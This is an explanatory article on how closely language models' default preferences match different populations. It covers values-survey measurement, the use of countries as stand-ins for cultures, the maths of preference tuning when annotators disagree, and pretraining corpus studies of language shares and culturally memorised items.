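# Cultural alignment between language model preferences and diverse user populations

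## What it means for a model's preferences to match a society's

Cultural alignment is the degree to which a language model's expressed preferences match those of a specified population, according to a specified measure. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to respond to users. People in very different societies now use the same few models, and they disagree about religion, family, authority and much else. A model that leans one way on these topics will suit some of them better than others. Researchers in this field try to find out whom it suits, by how much, and why.

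*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who types "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users want a reply that affirms their faith and wishes them strength from it, while others want a secular reply, such as a reminder that healing takes time. Both replies are kind and neither contains a factual error, so a test of accuracy cannot distinguish them. If a model nearly always writes the secular one, it has a preference, which here means a regular tendency toward one side of a question on which people differ.

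### Opinions, choices and recommendations

Researchers use the word "preference" for several kinds of model behaviour. One is the opinion a model states, such as the number it gives when asked how important God is in life on a scale from 1 to 10. Another is the option it picks when asked which of two condolence messages is better. A third is what it recommends when the user has offered no options. For example, it might suggest a counsellor, a priest, a support group or a novel to a grieving user.

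A model's answers to a values survey may not match how it behaves with users. It could rate God as unimportant in the survey and still send a user to a priest. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) point out that people's survey answers correlate with their behavior, but warn against assuming the same of language models.

A model's stated opinions also depend on how the researcher asks. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) asked twelve models the same ten survey questions in neutral, friendly and combative tones. Changing the tone hardly moved Qwen2.5-3B, but it moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on a standard map of the world's values, a distance comparable to that between real countries. When tone changes a model's answers that much, there is little reason to say the model holds an opinion. The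 language of a prompt can also change a model's recommendations. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, a study of mental health advice, models that read about a friend's symptoms in English judged the depression more severe, and were more likely to suggest a therapist, than when they read the same information in Chinese.

A model's default preference is the answer, choice or recommendation it gives when the prompt names no country, culture or persona. Country prompting tells the model to answer as, or for, a person from a named country. Tao and colleagues' default prompt was "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." Their country prompts added a place of birth and residence, such as "born in Thailand and living in Thailand". Strictly speaking, even their default prompt gives the model a minimal persona. In *People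 Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) sent their survey questions with no such instruction, which is closer to what an ordinary user does.

Country prompting tests whether a model can produce a Thai answer on request. A grieving user usually gets the default answer, because few people in that state begin by stating their nationality. Zhang and colleagues argue that models have generally learned about the values they fail to express, and that the problem is in their default answers.

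### Whose text and whose judgement

A model acquires its defaults over several stages of training, and different people have a say at each.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, much of it from the web. The corpus therefore mainly represents people who write a great deal online, especially in English. Wightman and colleagues suggest this as one reason Europeans who spend the most time on the internet match the models' stated values comparatively well. But it does not explain why Europeans who spend the least time online also match well.

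The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example prompts and answers. It turns a program that continues text into one that replies to people. The model learns to imitate whoever wrote the answers, which is often another model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives the sources of the 2.1 million SFT examples used for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. About 302,000 of them come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between ChatGPT and its users, and only 7,132 come from OpenAssistant, a set that volunteers wrote. At least 270,000 more are mathematics exercises, which presumably contain few views on faith or family.

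In preference tuning, the next stage, judges compare answers to the same prompt, and training shifts the model toward the preferred answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score. They usually assume that the chance of a judge preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores (the Bradley–Terry model). The language model then generates answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model.

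Either way, the judges' taste affects the result, and there may be few judges. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many preference judgements come from a very small pool of annotators, sometimes inside the developer's own organisation. Outsiders can seldom check this. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, found that Google's Gemini reports mention attention to gender, age and ethnicity in "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives" but do not make clear whether these include the preference data.

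Sometimes no person judges the answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs, a large version of the Chinese model Qwen wrote the preferred answer and a very small version wrote the rejected one. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) argues that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than the quality of either. That may well hold for mathematics, but on questions about grief or marriage, it means that an American model learns to prefer whatever the larger Qwen wrote. In a last stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the reward comes from checks such as whether a sum is right, and few cultural questions have answers that can be checked this way.

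The obvious remedy is to widen the pool of annotators, which can mean making it more diverse or more representative. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls a pool diverse if it contains a wide range of relevant differences, and representative if its make-up roughly matches that of the actual population. Ten annotators from ten countries would be diverse but would not represent any particular population. Even an ideal pool can choose only among the responses the model produces. Zhang and colleagues observe that if the model never drafts a condolence that mentions faith, no comparison in the data will show that anyone wanted one.

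### Turning a culture into numbers

Researchers need to measure a society before they can say how close a model is to it. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2024) starts from an anthropological definition of culture that includes people's beliefs, practices and interactions, and the objects they make. Questionnaires capture little of this, but they can capture values, so most studies measure those instead.

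The usual source is the World Values Survey (WVS), which has surveyed national samples about religion, politics, family and trust since the early 1980s. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) notes that the organisers adapt the questions to native or dominant regional languages. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and, together with a sister survey, covers more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries or regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. The organisers began an eighth wave in January 2024 and planned to run it until 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*. Studies published in 2026 therefore compare new models with answers people gave before or during the pandemic.

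The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the survey to place countries on two axes, the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions:

| Dimension | What it concerns | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional versus secular-rational values | How large a role religious doctrine plays in a society | How important is God in your life? |
| Survival versus self-expression values | How far people plan their lives free of obligations to kin | Can you trust most people, or do you need to be very careful? |

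The descriptions follow the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023). The questions come from the Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values*, which lists all ten items used to make the map. The other items include national pride, abortion, homosexuality, happiness and signing a petition.

To build the map, Tao and colleagues put the ten answers on a common scale and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of answers that vary most across respondents. Two of these sums, rescaled, give each respondent's coordinates, and a country's point is the mean of its respondents' coordinates. The same weights turn a model's ten answers into a point (x, y). The distance between the model and a country at (a, b) is √((x − a)² + (y − b)²), and a smaller distance means closer cultural alignment.

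The cultural map's two dimensions leave out much of the variation in the survey data. They account for 39% of the variation in Tao and colleagues' reconstruction, and for more than 70% in Inglehart and Welzel's analysis of differences between countries. The analyses are not identical, but the gap suggests that the map describes nations much better than it describes the people in them. The map is not neutral either. The World Values Survey (WVS) interprets the general drift toward secular and self-expression values as an "emancipatory moral progression", which many traditional respondents would reject. Wightman and colleagues raise two more practical concerns. Some survey researchers doubt that WVS scores are comparable outside rich post-industrial democracies, and the questions and published results are very probably in current models' training data.

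The other borrowed idea is WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) coined the term in *The Weirdest People in the World?* to criticise psychology's reliance on such subjects. In leading journals, 96% of research subjects came from countries with 12% of the world's population, and where comparisons existed, WEIRD subjects were frequently outliers. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* cites later reviews in which such participants still make up 70–90% of samples. Researchers on language models apply the label to training data, annotators and the models' answers. The label fits this work loosely in one respect, because Henrich and colleagues deliberately left personal values out of their review. Everyone already expected values to vary, and the review was aimed at findings that psychologists had taken to be universal.

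### A country standing in for a culture

The main weakness of this work is that it nearly always defines a culture as a country or, failing that, a language, so it usually treats a devout farmer and an atheist student in the same country as members of one culture. *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment* (Wu, Chin and colleagues, 2025) examined 105 benchmarks and found that region and language together made up two thirds of the ways the benchmarks defined a cultural group.

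Wightman and colleagues compared the answers of 50,116 European Social Survey respondents, from 29 European countries and Israel, with the default answers of ten models. They scored each question by dividing the gap between the person's answer and the model's by the number of answer options, then subtracting the result from 1. Country of residence alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in people's average scores, depending on the model. Fifteen social characteristics, including education, income and religion, explained a similar amount or less. All the factors combined explained at most 42.8% of the variation for any model, so most of it remained unexplained.

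When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples so that every country had roughly the same social make-up, the differences between countries barely shrank, so nationality is not merely a proxy for schooling or wealth. The choice of questions matters more. For most of the models, country explained much less on 21 items about abstract personal values than on the wider set, which included political and social issues. A country is therefore a reasonable stand-in for public opinion but a poor one for an individual's outlook, at least in Europe, where the differences may be milder than across the world.

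Some researchers try to refine the use of nationality as a proxy for culture. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) sorts ten countries into single-culture and multi-culture groups by an index of ethnic fractionalisation. This helps with countries like India or Nigeria, but it makes ethnicity the proxy for culture instead.

### The average, the range and the person asking

Even with a perfect measure of a population's views, "matching" the population could mean reflecting its average view, covering its range of views, or serving the individual user. Studies often shift between these meanings.

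Suppose that 60% of a country's users want a condolence message that affirms faith and 40% want a secular one, and that a model always writes the religious message. The model matches the typical user's preference, but 40% of users get a reply they did not want. It also matches the range of views poorly, because it always gives the same answer even though users are divided.

Suppose 60% of users prefer a religious reply and 40% prefer a secular one. A model that picks between the two at random in those proportions matches the society's distribution of preferences exactly, but a randomly chosen user has only a 52% chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) of getting the reply they prefer. That is worse than the 60% chance with a model that always gives the religious reply. To serve everyone, the model has to find out which reply each user prefers, either from the conversation or by asking.

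The average of people's ratings can also be a rating that nobody gave. If 60% of people rate the importance of God at 10 and 40% rate it at 1, the mean is 6.4, and a model that says 6 would look well aligned on that item. The same problem arises when developers average their annotators' scores. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) mentions HelpSteer2, a preference dataset that at first gave only the mean of five annotators' scores. A middling mean could come from five lukewarm annotators or from strong disagreement among them, and users of the data couldn't tell which until an update added the individual annotations.

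Tao and colleagues measure how well a model matches a society's average, which they explicitly ask for with the words "average human being" in their prompt. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares models with the whole distribution of answers in each country. Wightman and colleagues score the match for each person individually. A model could do well on the first measure and poorly on the other two. Country prompting may even encourage this if it leads the model to give the same stereotyped answer for every member of a nation. This loss of variation within a group is called flattening.

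The harm to minorities adds up across topics. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a user whose preferences on formality, level of detail and style are all in the minority, so an averaged model gets all three wrong. If three independent questions each split users 60 to 40, a model that always sides with the majority fully suits 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 of them, or about 22%. Most existing tests would not detect the mismatch for the other 78%, because 97.1% of the 105 benchmarks that Wu and colleagues examined focus on the majority view.

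## What theory says one reward function learns from people who disagree

Preference tuning usually gives each answer a single score, even when raters disagreed. Simple algebra shows what that score measures and how a model trained toward high scores will behave.

### From judgements to a tuned model

Take the grieving user again, and two possible replies: A, which is secular, and B, which affirms the user's faith. With r(A) and r(B) as their rewards, the Bradley–Terry model takes the form

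P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the rewards are equal, a judge picks A half the time. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises that to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. Developers fit the rewards by finding the values that make the recorded judgements most probable. With two replies and many judgements, if A wins a share p of the comparisons, the fitted gap is log(p/(1 − p)).

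The developers then tune the language model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the model they started with. That starting point, normally the model after SFT, is the reference model. The penalty is there partly because reward scores become unreliable for text unlike the reference model's. Its size is b times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the tuned model's answers, of the log of the ratio between their new and old probabilities. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, start from the known solution to this problem:

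π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z.

Here π(y) is the probability that the ideal tuned model gives answer y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the same answer, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Dividing the equation for A by the equation for B removes Z:

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/b).

So the tuned model's odds depend on its starting odds and on the reward gap divided by b. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so in theory what follows applies to both.

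### A worked example

Suppose 90% of the annotators come from group 1, whose members prefer A 80% of the time, and 10% come from group 2, whose members prefer A 20% of the time. Reply A wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 of the comparisons, so the fitted reward gap is log(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. If the reference model writes A and B equally often and b is 0.25, the tuned model favours A by about 66 to 1. It writes B, the religious reply, only about 1.5% of the time, although 26% of the judgements favoured it.

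A skewed annotator pool and the optimisation both contribute to this. To separate their effects, the table shows the share of secular replies for three annotator pools and several values of b, always starting from an even split.

| b | 90% group 1, 10% group 2 | Half from each group | All group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.8% | 50% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 74.0% | 50% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 50% | 5.9% |
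| 0.25 | 98.5% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 99.997% | 50% | 0.0001% |

Each row shows the effect of the pool, and each column the effect of optimisation. At b = 1 the model reproduces the annotators' own proportions, and below 1 it exaggerates the majority's share. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that with no penalty, a 51% majority becomes 100% of the output, and calls this extreme case, in which the minority's answer vanishes, "preference collapse".

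Developers often use a very weak penalty. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes b = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better-scoring answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. That ratio holds for the ideal solution, and real training often stops well before reaching it. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the bias, but note that the target remains biased.

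The effect on users depends on which group they belong to. Suppose developers release the model from the 90/10 pool at b = 0.25, and measure fit as the chance that a user shown both replies would choose the one the model gave. Fit is 79% for group 1 and 21% for group 2. If users are split evenly between the groups, the average is 50%, and it would be the same for any mixture of A and B because a gain for one group is an equal loss for the other. An average satisfaction score would therefore not reveal how poorly the model fits group 2.

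If all the users come from group 2, the average fit is 21%. It would have been 80% at the same b if the annotators had also come from group 2, and 36% with the skewed pool and b = 1. So most of the loss of fit comes from the skewed pool, and stronger optimisation makes it worse. Stronger optimisation helps when the annotators resemble the users. If both come from group 2, lowering b from 1 to 0.25 raises the fit from 68% to 80%.

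All of this assumes that the reference model is equally likely to give either reply, which is unusual. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the reference model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preference probabilities were much closer to even. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible. These starting odds still affect the result after training. If the reference model writes the secular reply 1% of the time, training with the 74% majority and b = 0.25 raises that to only 40%.

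An evenly split pool is also less neutral than the table suggests, because its reward gap is zero and tuning leaves the model's starting odds unchanged. GX-Chen and colleagues point out more generally that among equally rewarded answers, tuning never promotes the rarer one, however weak the penalty. A model that wrote nine secular condolences for each religious one would keep that ratio after tuning, even though half of its annotators' judgements favoured the religious reply.

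Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a term that rewards varied output. On their measure, this brought the tuned model's preferences closer to the reward model's, by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for the smaller OPT-1.3B. The change addresses the exaggeration, but the model is still matched to whichever annotators supplied the preferences.

### Why the winner may not be the answer people value most

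With only two answers, the fitted reward is higher for the one the majority prefers. For more than two, *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard preference learning with "hidden context" ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats another drawn at random. Hidden context is anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's religion or nationality. Borda count is named after a voting rule in which a candidate earns points for every rival a voter ranks lower. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

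A Borda count records how often an answer wins and largely ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that reading about the grant lowers utility by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.2 points but loses 80% of the comparisons, so tuning trains the chatbot to leave it out.

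The rule can also pick an answer that hardly anyone likes much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of user who want a text summarised. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values a short summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0. The third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33, and the medium one averages 1. But if people always choose what they like better, the medium summary beats either rival two thirds of the time, because only one of the three types prefers that rival. The medium summary therefore has the highest Borda count despite having the lowest average utility. If the model starts out equally likely to write each summary and b = 0.25, the tuned model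 would write the medium one 89% of the time.

That figure depends on people choosing consistently. If they choose with Bradley–Terry noise, as Shirali and colleagues assume, strong preferences affect the data more, and the medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons. It still ranks first, but the tuned model would write it 34.5% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the Borda ranking agrees with average utility when individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, apart from some unusual distributions. This assumption is more plausible for two phrasings of a recipe than for condolences, where people probably differ more over a reply that mentions God than over one that suggests calling a friend.

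The winner can also depend on which other answers were in the comparisons. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two types of user favour different answers, and a third answer is a tolerable compromise for both. Raising the third answer's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two wins, even with infinite data. They found the same sensitivity when they estimated rewards from 5,101 Americans' answers to a Pew Research Center question about buying an electric car. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although "not at all likely" had the highest average reward, and a modest change in the sampling of alternatives changed the Borda winner.

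Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the single reward function as that of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's comparisons. They ask how much average utility a model can lose by serving this user. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person facing the widest possible gap picks the better answer 99.3% of the time. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best achievable average. Standard RLHF and DPO can do far worse once the penalty for drifting from the reference model is included. These results come from constructed worst cases, so they show how large the loss can be but give little indication of its typical size.

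### What anonymous comparisons leave out

Developers might hope to find the groups in the data afterwards and correct for them. If nobody recorded who made each judgement, they generally can't. The 74% in the worked example could come from several quite different populations:

| Population | A wins | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% group 1, 10% group 2 | 74% | 38.5% | 32% |
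| Everyone alike, choosing A 74% of the time | 74% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| 74% always choose A, 26% always choose B | 74% | 38.5% | 0% |

An anonymous dataset with one judgement per person contains only the first two columns of figures, which are identical for all three populations. A single default is reasonable in the population where everyone is alike, because the disagreement is noise, but in the population where everyone is consistent, it gives a quarter of the people the wrong reply every time.

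Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove the general version in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. Anonymous forced choices reveal the overall balance of preference, but cannot show whether disagreement comes from a lasting split between people, from noise, or from annotators who had no preference and had to pick anyway. Asking the same annotators the same question twice measures the lasting split, as the table's last column suggests, and letting them abstain reveals how many had no preference. Repeating the question assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, but some annotators will remember what they said, which would make the split look larger than it is.

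Repeated questions measure how much people disagree, but they do not show what each group wants. Shirali and colleagues, extending a result of Siththaranjan and colleagues, prove that even the ranking of answers by average reward cannot be learned without some information about the annotators. Collecting richer judgements can partly solve this problem. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that rankings of three or more answers can identify hidden types of annotator when comparisons of two cannot.

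The simplest remedy is to record group membership. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two equally common types of user, each of whom values only one of two answers. Any model that treats everyone alike achieves half of the possible welfare, while a model given each user's type achieves all of it. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the best single mix for the worst-served group was worth 1.08 times what their method delivered and 1.28 times what a method that ignored groups delivered. But their method requires users' group membership both during training and when answering, and a grieving user may not have revealed it. Some developers go further and train a separate reward model for each country.

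Good records do not help when the model seldom or never drafts a particular answer, the problem that Zhang and colleagues raised. If the model writes a religious condolence once in a thousand replies, only about 0.2% of sampled pairs contain one reply of each kind. Even if all the annotators belonged to group 2 and their reward were known exactly, tuning with b = 0.25 would raise the religious reply's share to only about 20%. If the reference model never writes that reply, the formula keeps its probability at zero whatever its reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes the corresponding problem for DPO, whose implied reward is undefined for an answer with zero reference probability and unreliable where that probability is small. Experiments with a limited set of candidate answers test how much this matters to real people.

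### A diverse pool still produces one score

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that recruiting a more diverse pool does not solve the problem, because developers still reduce everyone's judgements to one number per answer. Its example is the year of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, while Malaysia, which included Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. Either year can be a sensible answer, depending partly on where in the country a person lives, but a procedure that keeps only the top answer discards one.

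To test for this, Chua and colleagues recruited Malaysians from several ethnic groups and gave each of 107 prompts to three of them. The final sample had 20 participants. Raters marked each of three model-written responses as acceptable or unacceptable instead of choosing a winner. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each approved by two or more of the three raters. Chua and colleagues use the term "hidden consensus" for the approved responses that lose when only one can win.

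The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants approved 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If each rating were random and independent, with a 65% chance of approval, about 80% of prompts would still have two or more majority-approved responses. So the result shows that these raters often found several answers acceptable, but not that cultural differences were the reason. Some of the written justifications do suggest that they were. For instance, one group's rejected runner-up presented a village proverb as a gentle invitation instead of an insult.

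Chua and colleagues also did not train a reward model. A reward model would score all three responses, and if the scores were nearly equal, their relative odds would stay close to their starting values unless optimisation was strong enough to make the model settle on the response with the highest score.

Their argument about diversity is stronger than the 79% figure, and the tuning formula supports it. They cite a 2024 survey in which 49% of young Malaysians supported continued privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous groups) and 48% supported equal treatment regardless of race and religion. If a perfectly representative pool judged answers in those proportions, the reward gap would be about 0.02. With a moderate penalty, the model would keep its leaning from before tuning. With a very weak penalty, nearly every answer would favor the 49% side. Neither outcome would reflect the nearly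 even split in opinion.

### When one default is defensible

The pooled compromise is defensible. Copying the population's proportions is sometimes wrong. Rafailov and colleagues remark that if half of people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model to assert it half the time. Shirali and colleagues allow that a single policy may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A single policy is also unavoidable when the model cannot tell users apart. Ignoring how strongly people feel, as the Borda count does, has an advantage too. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

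For matters of taste, a model that almost always gives the majority's preferred reply also pleases more people than one that copies their split, as with the 60–40 condolences earlier. If the users really are 90% group 1 and 10% group 2, the tuned model gives people the reply they would have chosen 73% of the time, against 62% for a model that copied the 74–26 split. This defence fails if the annotators do not resemble the users, or if the minority cares much more than the majority. Even when it holds, members of group 2 get their preferred reply only about one time in five.

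Whether the defence applies to a given model therefore depends on who the annotators were, how lasting their disagreements are, what the model wrote before tuning, and how close training came to the optimum. The theory also treats each prompt separately and assumes the reward model records only what annotators prefer. In real reward models, what they learn from one prompt affects their scores on others, and they start out as language models that already have biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and friendship. The difference persisted when the researchers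 trained reward models from both base models on identical preference data, and they traced it to the pretrained models.

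## Corpus studies of how training text sets cultural defaults

Even reward models inherit leanings from pretraining, so corpus studies look for the source of those leanings in the pretraining text. They count what the text contains and compare the counts with what the model writes.

### Language shares

Most pretraining corpora draw heavily on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) reports that about 40% of its documents are in English, with Russian second. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated summary of the official statistics, lists 122 languages that each had less than 0.1% of the pages in a 2026 crawl. Amharic had 0.0046%. Gujarati had 0.0127%, about a sixtieth of its native speakers' share of the world's population.

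These are shares of pages, not of words. Common Crawl runs a language detector on each HTML page and reports the language the detector lists first. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 First Run on Tranco Series* (2026), which allows for multilingual sites, found that only 22% of pages on the million most visited sites were in English. The two counts cover different sites, so the counting method may not explain the whole gap.

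Developers' choices skew training text further toward English. Takase and Honda had open-weight models generate 100,000 passages each from an empty prompt, and used the mix of languages in the output to estimate the mix in the training text. Llama 2 is one of the few models with a published breakdown, and the method ranked its languages in broadly the right order. Its corpus was about 90% English. By this estimate, widely used open-weight models learned from a much higher proportion of English than Common Crawl contains.

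A language's share of web text predicts how well models handle it. *M-GATE* (2026) found a correlation of 0.86 between translation quality in 29 languages and the logarithm of their Common Crawl shares. Maltese did far better than its tiny share would suggest, perhaps because it is an official EU language with plenty of carefully translated text.

The language of training text is a poor guide to how well the text represents a culture. Spanish text may come from Mexico, Spain or Argentina, and the web address often doesn't show which, because Common Crawl cannot assign .com or .net pages to a region. English has the same problem. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) audits six widely used corpora for bias towards American English, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* reports that C4, a filtered English version of Common Crawl, leans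 heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and US news.

Text in a language may also poorly reflect the people who speak it. *FineWeb2* (2025) sorted web text into 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half the documents came from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. A model trained on such a corpus would learn many of these languages largely from translated scripture, regardless of what their speakers believe.

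For *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) had a language model label 5.6 million samples from ten datasets by whether they touched on topics such as food, holidays, norms or opinions. About 65% of their pretraining sample did, compared with 12% of the SFT prompts from Olmo 3's data and under 1% of a set of reasoning exercises. They describe a steady decline through the stages of training, but the preference data had more cultural content (18%) than the SFT data. The labels are also rough. Agreement between the labelling model and most human annotators ranged from 0.11 to 0.61 by language, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding languages to a dataset increased the number of places it covered but not the proportion of cultural content. The way people collected the data mattered more. Aya, a dataset that a multilingual community wrote by hand, reached 68%.

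### Tracing dishes and clothes to documents

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) used a method called MEMOED to try to connect particular answers to particular documents, which language counts cannot do. They applied it to OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, because its pretraining corpus, Dolma, is public and searchable.

The study prompted the model with unfinished text such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" and collected 300 continuations on food and 300 on clothing for each of 110 cultures. Another model then extracted the items named, such as miso soup or a kimono.

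Next they searched Dolma for documents that link each item to the culture. If a document names the culture at least as often as all others combined, it counts when the item appears within 2,048 tokens of the culture's name (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes). If it names the culture less often, but at least half as often as the others combined, the item must appear within two sentences of the name.

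An item's contribution score for a culture is the number of documents that qualify for that culture divided by the number that mention the item. If 1,000 documents mention a dish and 400 of them qualify for Vietnam, Vietnam's score is 0.4. Li and colleagues compare the scores of all the cultures for which the model named the item, and class the item as memorised for any culture whose score is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. When the model named an item for five or fewer cultures, they assign it to the highest-scoring culture if that score exceeds 1/110.

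| | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures with at least one memorised item | 97 of 110 | 45 of 110 |
| Average number of memorised items per culture | about 11 | about 2 |
| Average share of responses: items memorised for that culture | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Average share of responses: items memorised for another culture | 11% | 4% |
| Share of responses: items named for over half of all cultures | 79.2% | 91.1% |

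Cultures that appear more often in Dolma tend to have more memorised items. The rank correlation between the number of documents mentioning a culture and the number of its memorised items was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Memorised dishes made up 42% of the food responses for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad.

But for most cultures, the model mainly named the same 98 foods, such as chicken and rice, and 110 kinds of clothing, such as jeans and shirts. Each of these items came up for more than half of the cultures. Almost all of these clothing items appear at least 1,000 times as often in Dolma as the memorised ones. The model also assigned items from frequently mentioned cultures to other cultures, and sometimes described a Korean neighbour as wearing a kimono.

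These figures measure how distinctive an answer is, not how accurate it is. "Shirt" is probably a correct answer for what a neighbour from Trinidad is wearing, even though it isn't distinctive. The test also handles shared items badly. It assigns biryani to India and treats the dish as borrowed when the model names it for Pakistan, where it is equally local. And one value among six or seven can never lie 2.6 standard deviations above their mean, so no item that the model named for six or seven cultures could count as memorised. The table therefore probably understates what the model learned about individual cultures. People born in eight of the countries judged which items were emblematic of their culture, and their judgements matched MEMOED's results fairly well for clothing (0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1) but less well for food (0.67).

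Every prompt in the study names a culture, so the study does not measure default preferences directly. The items that appear regardless of the culture named are presumably close to what the model would write if the prompt named none.

### Why more text does not always help

In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) found a more complicated pattern in Arabic than MEMOED's correlations, which might suggest that a model simply needs more text about a culture. They compiled 58,086 Arab and Western names, places, dishes and other items in Arabic and English, placed them in passages based on social media posts, and asked the model to pick them out.

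In Arabic, Llama-3.3-70B identified 95.6% of Western places but only 80.7% of Arab ones. In English, it identified 99.9% and 98.6%. The gap between Western and Arab items also varied by type. It was 14 points for women's names and under one point for food, while for drinks the model did better on the Arab items.

The developers of the leading multilingual models do not publish their corpora, so Naous and Xu counted how often each item appeared in mC4, a public multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl. Accuracy was generally highest for items that appeared between 1,000 and 100,000 times. Models could do badly on items with fewer than ten appearances, but accuracy also dropped for items with more than a million, much more steeply in Arabic than in English.

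One reason is that many of the most frequent Arab items are also ordinary Arabic words. The dish name makloube, for example, also means "flipped". Models with about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% accuracy on frequent Arab place names that have a second meaning, while most models came close to 90% on frequent place names that don't. Western names rarely cause this difficulty because Arabic writers spell them by sound, and the result seldom matches an existing word.

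Farsi, Urdu and Pashto also use the Arabic script, which adds to the confusion. For example, the name of one Moroccan town is spelled the same as the Farsi word for "weight". Models did worse on Arab places and dishes whose spellings were common in these languages. Accuracy on personal names varied less, possibly because speakers of these languages use many of the same names.

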